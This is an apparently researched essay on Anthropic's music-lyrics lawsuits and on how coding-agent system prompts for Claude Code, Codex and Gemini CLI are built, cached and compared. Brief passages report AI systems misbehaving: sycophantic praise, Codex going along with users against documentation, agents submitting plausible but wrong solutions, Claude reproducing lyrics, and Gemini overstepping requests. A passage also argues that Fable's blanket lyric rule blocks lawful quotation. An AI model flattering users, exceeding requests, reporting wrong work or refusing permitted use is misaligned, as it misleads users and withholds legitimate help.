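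Under that decision, the system Anthropic had built to stop lyrics became a reason to think it knew about them. Anthropic had argued against this inference months earlier, as the title of Complete Music Update's *Guardrails aren’t proof of infringement says Anthropic* (2025) indicates. PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026) summarises a brief in which Anthropic says the publishers have since dropped those claims. Anthropic also argues in the brief that training on lyrics is fair use and that the person who prompts Claude is the one who infringes.

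In 2026, the same publishers filed a second suit over more than 20,000 songs, and BMG filed one over 493, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic seeks partial dismissal in music publishers’ $3B lyrics suit* (2026). Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now* reports that in early November Judge Lee dismissed claims in the second Concord case but allowed the publishers to amend their complaint.

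Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell Music sued Anthropic on 28 August 2026, according to Novaknown's *Anthropic’s Claude Is Facing the Music Publishers Now* (2026). They accuse it of taking lyrics and sheet music from pirated books, websites and scanned copies, training Claude on them, and letting Claude reproduce lyrics for users. *Sony and Warner Music sue Anthropic over alleged theft* (Hong, 2026) reports that they want up to $150,000 per song and $25,000 for each removal of copyright information. The $3 billion that Concord and the others seek in their second case also comes to about $150,000 per song.

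Willison published the comparison of the two Fable prompts five days after Sony and Warner filed their suit, and doubted that the timing was a coincidence. The ban on writing out melodies gives this guess some support, since the new suit covers sheet music as well as words. But Anthropic doesn't explain the change in the prompt, and the ban on lyrics predates the suit. Claude 4 had one in May 2025, and the copy of the Opus 4.8 prompt from May 2026 already included an instruction to keep refusing if the user asked again. The 2025 agreement had also required Anthropic to protect lyrics in each new model. At most, the suit may have led Anthropic to expand the rule and move it into the core prompt. Willison suggests a different reason for the ban on characters, which is that Fable may now draw well enough for copying to be a problem.

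### How well Claude obeys

In Concord Music Group's *Plaintiffs’ Notice of Motion and Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026), the publishers say that Claude produced exact or nearly exact lyrics for all 499 songs when their investigators asked for them. They say it also did so in response to dozens of indirect requests, and a linguist they hired confirmed the overlap.

The figure comes from the publishers, who are one side of a lawsuit, and it counts songs that Claude reproduced at least once, not the share of requests that succeeded. The publishers also say Anthropic adopted the guardrails after the fact, so some or all of these answers may predate them. The figure is good evidence that Claude learned the lyrics in training, but much weaker evidence of how well it follows its current instructions.

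Anthropic says the publishers' complaint in the second Concord suit contains no example of infringing output. PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks the court to dismiss BMG's lyrics-output claim* (2026) reports that the company has also moved to dismiss that claim, but only for newer Claude models. Both positions would make sense if newer models rarely reproduce lyrics, but the lack of an example in a complaint is not a test of how often they do. Even if newer models reliably refuse, the cause could be training, separate filters or the prompt.

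### Fifteen words and fair use

US courts decide fair use by weighing four factors together, rather than by counting words: the purpose of the copying, the nature of the original, how much the copier took, and the effect on the market for the original. Copying a small part of a work can still be unlawful. The publishers' motion cites a case in which the Supreme Court ruled against a magazine that had copied 300 words from a manuscript of more than 200,000. But a critic who quotes forty words to dispute them may have a strong claim to fair use. Anthropic's fifteen-word limit is company policy and has no special significance in law.

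A company has good reasons to set a stricter limit than the law does. A model can apply a numerical limit far more consistently than a four-factor test that even judges find hard. Anthropic also answers a huge number of requests for paying customers, so a mistake could be repeated many times, with damages of up to $150,000 per work. An assistant that reads articles and retells them at length could also take readers away from the people who wrote them, which bears on the fourth factor.

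The objection is that the limits forbid a lot of lawful quotation. US law names criticism, teaching and research among its examples of fair use, and these often depend on exact words. If a student asks why a line in a song works, Claude can't repeat the line. Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says* reports that Judge Lee suggested "mash-up" lyrics, which combine pieces of existing songs, might be fair use. She has not ruled on this, and at a later hearing she called Anthropic's fair use arguments "slippery", according to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*. Fable 5.1 is not allowed to reproduce even part of a lyric, so its rule probably forbids some mash-ups that a court would permit.

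The objection is weaker for lyrics than for prose. People often want lyrics for their own sake, licensed sites provide them, and a few lines are a substantial part of a song. With a news article or report, the user often needs one or two exact sentences to check a claim, and a link is a poor substitute if the page is long or behind a paywall.

The limits are hardest to defend for text in the public domain. US federal statutes and court opinions are not under copyright, but in the May 2026 copy, Anthropic tells Claude to assume that everything on the internet is. The exact wording of these texts often matters more than a paraphrase, so a user who asks what a federal law says should get the exact sentence, even if it is sixty words long. Anthropic could exempt such texts at little legal risk, as it has done for old poems.

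## What a coding agent is told and how its prompt is assembled

A coding agent works inside one person's project, so part of its system prompt has to describe that project and the session. This part covers the working folder, the computer's operating system, the outside services the user has connected, and whether anyone is there to answer questions. These facts are available only when a session starts, so the harness assembles the prompt then, choosing from prepared passages and filling in details such as the date.

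Piebald, a maker of developer tools, extracts the prompts from each release of Claude Code. Its collection, *Claude Code System Prompts* (2026), held 515 passages in June 2026. Many of them never reach the main model in a given session. Some describe tools the user may not have, and others are for separate jobs, such as titling a session or summarising a long conversation. One of the longest, at more than 16,000 tokens in two parts, instructs Claude to act as a security monitor and check what a coding agent is doing.

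### Two sessions, two prompts

In April 2026, Breunig used the leaked source code to work out how Claude Code selects the passages in its system prompt. The resulting list has 28 passages and a marker. The seven passages before the marker cover the model's role, general rules about the system, coding, risky actions, tool use, tone and answer length. Nearly every session includes all seven, though several exist in more than one version. Most of the 21 passages after the marker are included only under certain conditions.

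Suppose a developer opens Claude Code on a Mac to fix a login bug. The project is a git repository, a folder whose history git records, and the developer has connected a database server. Memory is on, and so are sub-agents, which are extra copies of the model that take over part of a task.

The same developer also runs an unattended job on a Linux machine, where Claude summarises log files in Japanese. This job uses an "output style", a set of instructions the developer wrote, with Claude Code's own coding rules switched off. The folder is not a repository, and memory, sub-agents and the tool for asking questions are all off. By Breunig's list, the two prompts would differ like this:

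| Passage | Login bug | Log summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Role | Helps with software engineering | Follows the user's output style |
| Coding rules | Present | Absent |
| System rules, risky actions, tone | Present | Present |
| When to ask the user a question | Present | Absent |
| Sub-agents and memory | Present | Absent |
| Environment | Mac, project folder, model name | Linux, log folder, model name |
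| Language | Absent | Reply in Japanese |
| Output style | Absent | The developer's text |
| Connected servers | The database server's instructions | Absent |
| Repository status | Branch, recent commits, changed files | Absent |

Claude Code also has around 50 tool definitions, many with conditions of their own. The harness adds the project's instruction file, usually called CLAUDE.md, and attaches reminders to the user's messages, for example that Claude is still supposed to be planning.

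One person's sessions may differ much less than these two. In *Arbiter*, Mason (2026) analysed 49 sessions recorded over five days in March 2026. Within a single version of Claude Code, the prompts differed only in their description of the environment (the folder, the date and the state of the repository). Mason doesn't report changing any settings between sessions, so the result fits Breunig's list. Two developers with different settings could still get quite different prompts.

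### The cache boundary

To save computation, the marker in the middle of the list separates text that many sessions share from text that belongs to one session. The marker itself never reaches the model.

A language model has to process its whole context before it can write anything. The result for each token depends only on that token and the ones before it, so if two requests begin with identical text, the company can store its work on the shared beginning in a cache and reuse it for the second request. A changed word makes the stored work useless from that word on. If the name of the user's folder were in the first line, two users in different folders could share nothing, so the harness puts such details after the marker.

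Caching the shared beginning of a prompt saves a lot of money. When Anthropic (2026) added Claude Fable 5.2 to Claude Code in November, it charged $8 per million input tokens, but only $0.20 per million for tokens read from the cache. In a session with 100 calls to the model, a shared beginning of 5,000 tokens would cost $4.00 at the full price and about 10 cents from the cache, not counting the cost of storing it the first time.

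In the example above, the output style changes the opening line, so the Japanese job can't reuse the work stored for the login session, even though several later passages in the two prompts are identical.

Mid-session changes are awkward for the same reason. Claude Code recomputes the instructions from connected servers at every turn, since a server may connect or drop out. sugarforever's *Chapter 10* shows that the name of the function for such passages begins with "DANGEROUS", presumably to warn programmers that changing a passage invalidates the cache after it. In June 2026 Claude Code gained a command that moves a session to another folder without rebuilding the cache, according to Anthropic's *What's new* (2026). Codex handles permissions with a separate message, which it inserts at the start and again whenever the user changes the settings (OpenAI, 2026).

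### Different rules for Anthropic's staff

The leaked code checks whether the user works for Anthropic, and employees got different instructions from everyone else.

Both groups got the general rule against unrequested changes. Employees also got a rule on code comments. Claude was to write none by default, and to add one only when the reason for a piece of code wasn't obvious, as with a workaround for a particular bug.

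Anthropic told Claude to go straight to the point and be "extra concise" with outside users. With employees, it told Claude to write for a person rather than a log file, and to assume that the reader hadn't seen most of its tool calls. Claude was also to write employees no more than 25 words between tool calls, and no more than 100 words in a final answer unless the task needed more.

The code doesn't include a reason for the split. The staff versions may have been trials. In *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026), Anthropic's Cat Wu explains that the team gives new features to colleagues first and releases them only if enough colleagues keep using them. The comment rule seems to have passed from staff to customers in this way. In Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026), published in July, the engineer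 Thariq Shihipar quotes a rule from the old prompt that starts with the same words, "default to writing no comments", and doesn't describe it as a rule for staff. Because of the split, an employee's account of how Claude Code talked or commented in the spring of 2026 describes a different prompt from the one customers had.

### The habits behind the rules

Most of the coding rules counter something that models tend to do. Anthropic rarely names the habit, so outsiders usually have to infer it, but OpenAI's public repository sometimes gives the reason for a rule. In October 2025 OpenAI (2025) strengthened a rule that Codex should label each block of code with its programming language. The note on the change mentions reports that the editor guessed the wrong language for unlabelled blocks and coloured the code incorrectly. Willison (2026), in *Quoting OpenAI Codex base_instructions*, records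 a ban on mentioning goblins, raccoons, pigeons and other creatures unless they are clearly relevant. OpenAI presumably added it because the model had been bringing them up.

*Claude Code System Prompt*, a full capture from 9 December 2025, tells Claude to use dedicated tools for files (Read, Edit and Write) and to keep the command-line shell for jobs such as running tests. Without such a rule, models often use shell commands like cat and sed, which are common in their training data. These commands work, but they make it harder for the harness, the program that runs the model, to detect that a file is about to change. Wu told Willison that the Edit tool exists so that the program can recognise a change with certainty and show it to the user for approval. The rule therefore helps the user more than the model. By July 2026 the Claude Code team had replaced its dedicated search tools with the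 shell, and Wu thought Edit could probably be removed too for users who let a classifier approve actions.

Claude must also read code before proposing changes to it. Otherwise, it may guess what a file contains or rely on an old reading after the user has edited the file. nilenso's *Weird system prompt artefacts* quotes a more specific rule from Cursor, another coding agent, that the model must reread a file before changing it if it hasn't opened the file within its last five messages.

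The rules on comments have changed most often. An early version of Claude Code banned comments unless the user asked for them. *Claude Code 2.0 System Prompt Changes* reports that Anthropic removed the ban in September 2025, with the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5, and suggests that training had probably made it unnecessary. But the December capture, from a session with the same model, allows comments only where the logic isn't self-evident. Anthropic would have had little reason to bring back even a milder rule if training had stopped the model from commenting too much.

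Google's system prompt for Gemini CLI forbids the model to talk to the user through code comments. In *How System Prompts Define Agent Behavior*, Breunig (2026) traces models' habit of doing this to the many conversations programmers have left in real code. Breunig also says that Claude Opus 4.5 will reason in comments if a developer turns off its separate thinking.

Anthropic, Cursor and Moonshot, the maker of Kimi CLI, all want their agents to make several tool calls at once where possible. If Claude needs to read three files, it can request all three in one message, which takes one round instead of three. It has to wait when one call depends on another, such as when it must create a folder before writing a file there. Breunig suspects that models default to single calls because most of their training examples proceed one step at a time.

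Other rules keep Claude from doing more than the user asked. When asked to fix a bug, Claude shouldn't tidy the surrounding code, add settings nobody requested, or handle errors that can't occur. Anthropic prefers three similar lines of code to a shared helper function written too early. The user has to review any extra code, even if it is good.

Anthropic's instructions let Claude act without asking when the user can undo the result. Claude may edit files and run tests freely, but it should ask before it deletes files, posts to an outside service, or force-pushes, which overwrites a project's shared history. Vaughan's *The DNA of Coding Agents* quotes a further rule that approving an action once doesn't approve it in every context.

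Claude is supposed to keep its answers short because they appear in a terminal window. Before September 2025, it had to stay under four lines. Anthropic then turned this limit into a description of what a concise answer generally looks like.

Anthropic told Claude to avoid excessive praise such as "You're absolutely right", but according to nilenso the praise continued. The rule disappeared with Claude Opus 4.6, and nilenso credits its removal to better training.

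### Rules inside the tool definitions

Many of Claude Code's rules are in its tool definitions rather than its system prompt. In version 2.0, the system prompt had 169 lines and the tool definitions had 851. In the shell tool's definition, for example, Anthropic tells Claude not to use the shell to read or edit files, and explains when to combine commands and when to send them separately.

The strictest rules on git seem to be there as well. Version 2.0 forbade Claude to commit changes (record them in the project's history) unless the user asked, to skip the project's automatic checks, or to force-push to the main branch. The December capture of the system prompt contains none of these rules, although it is described as complete. *Claude Code 2.0 System Prompt Changes* guesses that the git rules were written in response to real incidents, which would explain why they became stricter while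 Anthropic was relaxing others.

Even a tool's parameters can guide behaviour. Shihipar's example is the to-do list tool, in which each item is pending, in progress or completed. Claude can largely work out how to use the list from those three options, without a written explanation.

### Codex CLI and Gemini CLI

In Codex's public repository, OpenAI keeps separate prompt files for different models. Google assembles Gemini CLI's prompt from parts, much as Anthropic does.

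The companies differ most on how much an agent should do without asking the user. In the prompts for its general models, OpenAI tells Codex to keep working until the problem is completely solved, and to assume that the user wants changes to the code unless the request clearly suggests otherwise. nilenso's *Codex CLI vs Claude Code on autonomy* contrasts this with Claude Code, where Anthropic encourages Claude to ask when it needs a decision or wants to check an assumption. But OpenAI also tells Codex to do exactly what the user requested in existing projects, and to be ambitious only in new ones.

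Google has two versions of its rule. If a user is present, Gemini should confirm before going clearly beyond the request, and should explain how to do something if that is all the user asked. If nobody is present, it should use its best judgement and not ask. Vaughan calls Gemini CLI the most proactive of the agents because of a different line, which tells it to take follow-up actions that a request directly implies. The developer Daniela Petruzalek, whom Vaughan cites, blamed that line for 80 per cent of her problems with the tool. Because Google's instructions include both lines, the model has to decide whether a step is an implied follow-up or an expansion that needs permission.

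Suppose a user asks each agent to fix a wrongly formatted date in a project that has no tests. OpenAI tells Codex not to add tests to such a project. Google tells Gemini that fixing a bug includes adding tests. Claude Code's core prompt has no general rule on tests, according to Vaughan, but its ban on unrequested additions suggests that it should fix the date without adding any. If each agent follows its instructions, the results will differ because of the prompts, though a user comparing them might attribute the difference to the models.

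Codex's prompt covers planning in the most detail. OpenAI includes three examples of good plans and three of bad ones, and allows only one step in progress at a time. Defining variables for the colours is given as a good step, and making the styles look good as a bad one. Google gives Gemini CLI a separate planning mode, in which the model explores the project without changing it, drafts a plan and waits for approval. In the December capture, Anthropic told Claude to use its to-do list very often and never to estimate how long work would take.

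All three companies want short answers. Google limits them to fewer than three lines. OpenAI scales the length to the work, so a tiny change gets two to five sentences and a medium one may include up to two short code excerpts. Vaughan attributes OpenAI's limits to the files for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. This attribution is somewhat uncertain because the opening line Vaughan quotes from the GPT-5.1 file differs from the one in OpenAI's copy.

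OpenAI's instructions also depend on how it trained the model. It left the passages on autonomy and ambition out of the prompt for GPT-5.2-Codex, a version specialised for this agent. Vaughan counts 7,589 characters in that prompt, compared with 24,224 in the one for GPT-5.1. nilenso concludes that OpenAI had very likely trained the specialised model to be persistent. If so, Codex users get similar behaviour from both models, through the prompt in one and training in the other.

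Controls outside the prompt also limit an agent's independence. OpenAI's *Codex* documentation describes a sandbox, enforced by the operating system, that usually confines the agent to the current project, and an approval policy that determines when it must stop and ask. A prompt instruction to keep working doesn't let Codex bypass either one.

### Why the length counts disagree

Two counts published within weeks of each other in early 2026 differ on whether Claude Code or Codex has the longer prompt. Mason, who was looking for contradictions between instructions, counted 1,490 lines in Claude Code's prompt and 298 in Codex's. Breunig, who also swapped prompts between agents to see what changed, found that Claude Code's prompt was less than half as long as Codex's.

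Mason and Breunig measured different things. Mason took Claude Code's text from the published software package and included more than 15 tool definitions, commit templates, and instructions for teams of agents. For Codex, Mason counted one prompt file, without the formal tool definitions that the program sends separately. Breunig used prompts extracted from running sessions, and these apparently left out every agent's tool definitions.

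The September 2025 count makes this explanation convincing, because it gives both parts of Claude Code separately:

| Source | Claude Code | Codex CLI | Tool definitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mason | 1,490 lines | 298 lines | Counted for Claude Code only |
| Breunig | Less than half of Codex | More than double Claude Code | Apparently not counted |
| *Claude Code 2.0 System Prompt Changes* | 169 lines, plus 851 for tools | No count | Counted separately |
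| Vaughan | 6,000 to 10,000 tokens | About 8,500 tokens | Counted for both |

Claude Code's prompt has 169 lines, fewer than the 298 Mason gives for Codex. With the tool definitions added, it has 1,020 lines, more than three times Mason's figure for Codex. The ratios are rough because the versions differ, but the ranking reverses, as it does between Mason and Breunig.

Vaughan's figures are the fairest comparison because they cover everything each program sends with its first request. By this measure, Codex and Claude Code send about the same amount. The Codex figure comes from a developer's trace of real requests, while the range for Claude Code is wide and looks more like an estimate.

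Counting lines also distorts the comparison, though less. In Mason's data, Gemini CLI's prompt has fewer lines than Codex's (245 against 298) but more characters (27,000 against 22,000).

Mason also reports that Anthropic moved the tool definitions out of the prompt text between two versions in early 2026. This apparent change may be partly due to Mason's method, because the first version came from the package and the 49 recorded sessions came from live traffic. The December capture has no tool definitions in its text, so Claude Code was probably sending them separately months earlier.

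### The cut of July 2026

In July 2026 Anthropic announced that it had removed over 80 per cent of Claude Code's system prompt for its newest models, including Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5. Older models kept the full text. Wu told Willison that the team now maintains a different prompt for each model, so how the prompt is assembled also depends on which model the user picks.

Shihipar explains that the old rules were too rigid. Anthropic's engineers had found requests in which the system prompt, a skill (a file of instructions that Claude loads when needed) and the user gave conflicting instructions about code comments. The new rule is to match the surrounding code, including how many comments it has. Wu gave Willison a similar example. Claude had been told to verify every change to a web page, even when the user only wanted a word replaced. The team also deleted most of its examples because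 Claude did better without them.

Anthropic moved some of the missing 80 per cent instead of deleting it. It put the instructions for code review and verification into skills, and guidance on tools into the tool definitions, some of which Claude loads only when needed. The total amount of instruction has therefore probably fallen by less than 80 per cent, for the same reason that Mason's and Breunig's counts disagree.

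According to Anthropic, the cut caused no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. These mainly test whether Claude completes a task correctly. They are a weaker test of matters of taste, such as comments and length, which many of the old rules covered. Wu acknowledged that the team's tests of such behaviour were incomplete.

Other evidence also favours short prompts. OpenAI's advice for GPT-5.6, which Willison quotes, reports that leaner system prompts raised scores by roughly 10 to 15 per cent in a sample of internal coding tests and cut the number of tokens by 41 to 66 per cent. Pi, a coding agent by the programmer Mario Zechner, has a prompt of about 180 words and only four tools, and Vaughan describes its results on a benchmark of terminal tasks as competitive. Zechner thinks the leading models have been trained so much as coding agents that they no longer need the job explained.

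Outsiders can't easily check what remains in Claude Code's prompt. In July, Willison told Wu that people still had to intercept the program's traffic to read the prompt, and he asked Anthropic to publish it. Wu promised to pass on the request.

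## What happens when coding instructions are swapped or conflict

Claude Code and Codex have different prompts and work in different ways. To test whether the prompts explain the difference, Breunig and a co-author at the software company nilenso gave a model another product's instructions in February 2026.

### One model, two prompts

In one experiment, two agents attempted problems from SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of programming tasks from real projects. Both used Claude Opus 4.5, but one had Claude Code's system prompt and the other had Codex's.

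The agents with Claude Code's and Codex's prompts diverged almost immediately. The one with Claude Code's prompt tried a change, saw what broke and fixed it, while the one with Codex's prompt read until it understood the problem and then implemented a solution once. The same pattern appeared across many problems. Both agents used the same model on the same problems, so the prompt probably caused the difference.

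The write-up doesn't give the number of problems or repeated runs. It introduces the swap as a feature of OpenCode, an open-source coding agent that accepts custom prompts, but then says both agents ran in the Claude Code harness.

Every combination of model and prompt solved the chosen problems, so the experiment shows a change in how the agents worked but not in whether they succeeded. Breunig and the co-author conclude that the model sets a ceiling on an agent's performance and the system prompt determines whether the agent reaches it. Their results can't support this conclusion, which would need to be tested on problems hard enough that agents fail with one of the prompts.

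The swap also isn't quite a fair test of Codex's prompt, because OpenAI wrote that prompt for its own models. Some of the prompt's instructions may correct habits that Opus 4.5 doesn't have.

### The case for training

Even if a prompt can change how a model works, it may not cause the differences that users notice between products. nilenso linked Codex's greater autonomy to its prompt. But Pi, a minimal coding agent, gives every model the same short prompt by default, and at least one developer who has used both companies' models there still finds the difference in autonomy clear. If that developer is right, the difference probably comes from training.

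That is one person's impression, but a much larger study also found that models keep their own working styles in a shared harness. In *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories*, Badertdinov and Golubev (2026) analysed 143,209 recorded runs. They compared 60 pairs of agents that used the same harness but different models and had success rates within one percentage point of each other. The six measures they compared included the number of actions, the share spent exploring the code, and the number of tests run.

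All 60 pairs differed on at least two measures, and 58 differed on at least three. To see how much of this could be chance, the researchers split the runs of single agents in half and compared the halves. The halves differed on three or more measures less than 1 per cent of the time.

Some of the variation between models may come from settings. In the same harness, GPT-5.5 took about 24 actions per task at medium reasoning effort and 43 at the highest level tested.

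Some behaviors also persist when a model runs in a different harness. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) describes a test in which the user insists on something that the project's own documentation contradicts. Claude Code never went along with the user without mentioning the contradiction, and neither did Claude Opus 5 or Fable 5 in OpenCode. Codex went along every time. Each agent faced only six such tests, but the result suggests that Claude's resistance doesn't depend on Claude Code's prompt.

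Other habits depend heavily on the harness. Badertdinov and Golubev found that Claude Opus 4.7 made 37 per cent of its edits with a dedicated editing tool in a generic harness, and 92 per cent in Claude Code. Anthropic's instruction to prefer such tools may contribute to the difference, but Claude Code also provides different tools, so the comparison can't separate the instruction's effect from theirs.

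### Choosing a framework

In *How AI Coding Agents Actually Choose Your Stack*, Ong argues that when an agent starts a new application, its choices of framework, database and hosting come mostly from sources other than the system prompt. Ong works at Amplifying, a firm that measures which products coding agents choose, and bases the argument on 2,430 app-building runs with several versions of Claude Code.

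Claude's choices were highly consistent. For JavaScript projects, it chose the hosting company Vercel in all 86 answers about deployment and never chose Amazon, Microsoft or Google as its main option. Claude Opus 4.6 chose Drizzle, a database library, in all 29 of its picks in that category. But the passage Ong quotes from Claude Code's prompt doesn't name any product. Anthropic tells Claude to follow a project's conventions and use the libraries already there, but a new project doesn't have any conventions or libraries yet.

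Ong concludes that training data is the biggest influence, ahead of software already installed on the machine, vendors' documentation, and instruction files in the project. As evidence, Ong reports that Claude made the same choice about 76 per cent of the time when the researchers reworded a request.

That figure shows that the user's phrasing matters little, but it doesn't measure the system prompt's influence, because rewording a request doesn't change the system prompt. The absence of product names from the prompt is better evidence about its influence. The role of training data is an inference, because nobody trained a model on different data to see whether its choices changed. Amplifying also has a commercial interest in the subject, because it sells private benchmarks to the makers of developer tools.

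A written instruction can still settle the choice if it names a product. Ong's example is a line in a project's instruction file telling the agent to use Zustand, a library that keeps track of an application's data.

### Repository instruction files

*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) measures how such files, usually named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, affect an agent's work. The researchers built a benchmark of 138 tasks from 12 projects whose developers had written files for them. They ran each task without a file, with the developers' file and with one the agent had generated. They also tested generated files on 300 tasks from an older benchmark, SWE-bench Lite. The agents were Claude Code, Codex with two models, and Qwen Code.

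The agents followed the instructions. When a file mentioned uv, a Python package manager, they used it 1.6 times per task on average, compared with fewer than 0.01 times when no file mentioned it. They also ran more tests and read more files.

None of this reliably helped the agents complete their tasks. The developers' files raised the success rate by 2.4 percentage points on average, and the generated ones lowered it by 0.5 points on SWE-bench Lite and 2 points on the new benchmark. None of these changes was statistically significant. The generated files raised costs by 20 to 23 per cent, and the developers' files by up to 19 per cent. Many files included a project overview, but agents given one took just as long to reach the files they needed to change.

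These results come from Python projects with a single attempt per task, so they could have missed a small benefit. According to *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), some other studies found that such files helped agents succeed or finish faster, while others found no measurable effect on correctness.

A team that writes such a file may not care about the success rate. It may want every developer to use uv, and the file achieves that.

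### Does the prompt change how often agents succeed?

*What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026), the best test of whole harnesses so far, found that the choice of harness had little consistent effect on success. It tested seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness with a single tool. Claude Code sends about 16,600 tokens of system prompt and tool definitions with every request, compared with 7,000 for OpenCode and 800 for mini-SWE-agent.

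Agents don't always get the same result twice, so Liu and Han also repeated runs without changing anything. On 45 hard tasks, a repeat changed the outcome of 13 per cent of tasks (the median across pairs of runs). Switching the harness also changed 13 per cent, and switching the model changed 26 per cent. On a larger set of 445 tasks, the success rates of Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by only 0.2 percentage points, averaged over four models, even though Claude Code has twenty times as much text.

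Some models were exceptions. OpenCode was 8 to 9 points behind the other two harnesses with Qwen3.8-27B, but 14 points ahead of mini-SWE-agent with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hard tasks. The Qwen deficit seems to have come from OpenCode's program code, not its instructions. When a response hit the length limit, Claude Code asked the model to continue, and OpenCode didn't.

Two other studies also found little difference in success:

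- Arjmandi (2026), in *Harness or Model?*, compared Anthropic's and OpenAI's own harnesses with a neutral one on 80 private tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 did 1.25 points worse in its maker's harness and GPT-5.5 did 1.25 points better, both well within the margin of error.
- Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, tested 35 successive releases of Qwen Code with one fixed model. The success rate didn't improve significantly, although later releases used nearly twice as many tokens.

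A harness includes much more than its prompt, however. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) tested three harnesses with largely identical system prompts, and the agents still behaved differently. One harness, Goose, usually stopped when it was stuck, while another, OpenHands, more often submitted plausible but wrong solutions. Tokens per solved task varied by a factor of about 40.

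Experiments that change only the wording are rarer. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) cites one by Chen and colleagues, who added or removed instructions about writing tests and found that success changed by at most 2.6 percentage points. In *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents*, Weinberger and Hozez (2026) varied the user's instructions but kept the task the same. When they asked for several approaches, a comparison and then the best one, six models wrote 2.4 to 7.4 times as much reasoning as they did for the plain request. Overall success was 95.2 per cent, compared with 96.5 per cent for the plain request. Repeating the task made the prompt longer but had almost no effect on cost, so the extra reasoning came from what the instructions asked for.

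Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* gives the clearest evidence that a line in a system prompt can reduce success. On 16 April 2026 the company extended to customers the rule limiting the length of Claude's messages, which had applied only to staff in the leaked code. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no harm. After users complained about quality, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests. On one test, both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 scored 3 per cent lower with the rule, and Anthropic withdrew it on 20 April.

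This supports a modest version of the claim that a prompt can keep a model from doing its best, since a rule about style affected the quality of the code. The drop was small and appeared in one evaluation, and Anthropic says the rule hurt quality in combination with other prompt changes.

### Contradictions inside one prompt

In *Arbiter*, Mason looked for conflicting instructions in the system prompt of Claude Code version 2.1.50. Mason divided the prompt into 56 blocks and labelled each by its subject and by whether it was a requirement, a prohibition, advice or information.

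Mason then compared the blocks in pairs, using five rules for detecting problems. Checking every pairing against every rule would have taken 56 × 56 × 5, or 15,680, checks. Most blocks have nothing to do with one another, so a filter reduced this to between 100 and 200 pairs worth examining. The result was a list of 21 problems:

| Type of problem | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Direct contradiction | 4 | Always use the to-do list, but never use it when committing code |
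| Overlap | 13 | The rule to read a file before editing it appears in three places, in different words |
| Unclear priority | 2 | Make tool calls in parallel, but carry out the steps of a commit in a set order |
| Hidden dependency | 2 | Planning mode restricts the editing tools, and a general rule forbids editing through the shell |

Some of these are hardly faults. An agent meant only to plan shouldn't edit files by any route, so Anthropic may have intended the last example. The overlaps do no harm while the versions agree, though an engineer who changes one could forget to change the others.

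All four contradictions come from one conflict over the to-do tool, TodoWrite. In two passages, Anthropic told Claude to use it constantly, with phrases such as "VERY frequently" and "ALWAYS use". In two others, on committing code and on opening a pull request (a proposal to merge changes into a project), it told Claude not to use the tool. Each passage in favour conflicts with both passages against, which makes four contradictions.

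A developer might ask Claude to fix a login bug, run the tests and commit the result. Claude would make a to-do list with three items, as the general rule requires, and tick off the first two as it finished them. It would then start the commit, but to mark the last item as finished it would have to call TodoWrite, which the commit instructions forbid. Updating the list would break a rule containing the word "NEVER", but if Claude obeyed that rule, the list might still show the commit as outstanding after it was finished.

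A person would probably treat the commit rule as an exception to the general one, and Claude may well do the same. Mason rates the contradictions as critical, meaning certain to cause incorrect behaviour. That seems too strong for this example, where the worst result is an out-of-date list or an unnecessary tool call.

Mason found a potentially more serious problem in Gemini CLI. A user can ask the agent to save a preference, such as always using a particular test program. When a conversation gets too long, the harness has the model replace it with a summary in a fixed format. Google describes this summary in its instructions as the agent's only memory of what came before, but the format has no field for saved preferences. Mason concludes that every summary will delete them. In January 2026 Google fixed an endless loop in the summarising system but did not add the missing field.

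The conclusion depends on where the harness keeps the preferences. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven agents, describes context files that Gemini CLI loads separately from the conversation, including a private memory index. If the harness supplies saved preferences from such a file after each summary, the missing field does no harm. Someone could test this by saving a preference, forcing a summary and checking whether the agent still follows it, but Mason didn't.

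Google also told Gemini to write a sentence explaining each tool call before making it, but to keep its output to fewer than three lines and not narrate its tool use mechanically. Mason considers these rules impossible to follow together in any task with several calls. But if the line limit applies to each message separately, one short sentence before each call fits within it. Gemini would then only have to make each sentence informative enough not to count as mechanical.

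### How far to trust the Arbiter findings

Mason analysed text without running the agents, so the paper doesn't show that any of these conflicts caused a failure. Mason acknowledges this and cites Gloaguen and colleagues' finding that generated instruction files reduce success as partial evidence that such faults matter in practice. In the current version of their paper, that reduction isn't statistically significant.

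The 21 problems also depend on one author's labels, which aren't entirely consistent. Mason reports that a simple automatic check could have found all of them except the planning-mode problem. But the paper's list marks that problem as detectable and gives a different exception.

Mason also asked several language models to read the prompts and note anything interesting. They made 116 observations about Claude Code's prompt, 21 about Gemini CLI's and 15 about Codex's. These totals aren't a measure of quality, because Claude Code's prompt is much longer and ten models read it, while three read Gemini CLI's and two read Codex's. Each model also had to look for things that earlier ones had missed, so more readers meant more observations.

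Some of the conflicts may be gone, because Anthropic had reorganised the prompt by version 2.1.71, in March 2026, and cut most of it for newer models in July.

When instructions conflict, it is hard to predict which one a model will follow. *Prompt Governance?* (2026), a review of research on system-level instructions, reports that models resolve such conflicts with only moderate accuracy. In some experiments, models followed the lower-priority instruction more reliably than the higher-priority one.

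### When there are too many rules

Instructions can also interfere with each other without being contradictory. In an example from *Instruction Stacking Collapse* (2026), GPT-5-mini received eight instructions at once. It followed the instruction to answer in JSON (a structured data format), but doing so broke four others without any warning.

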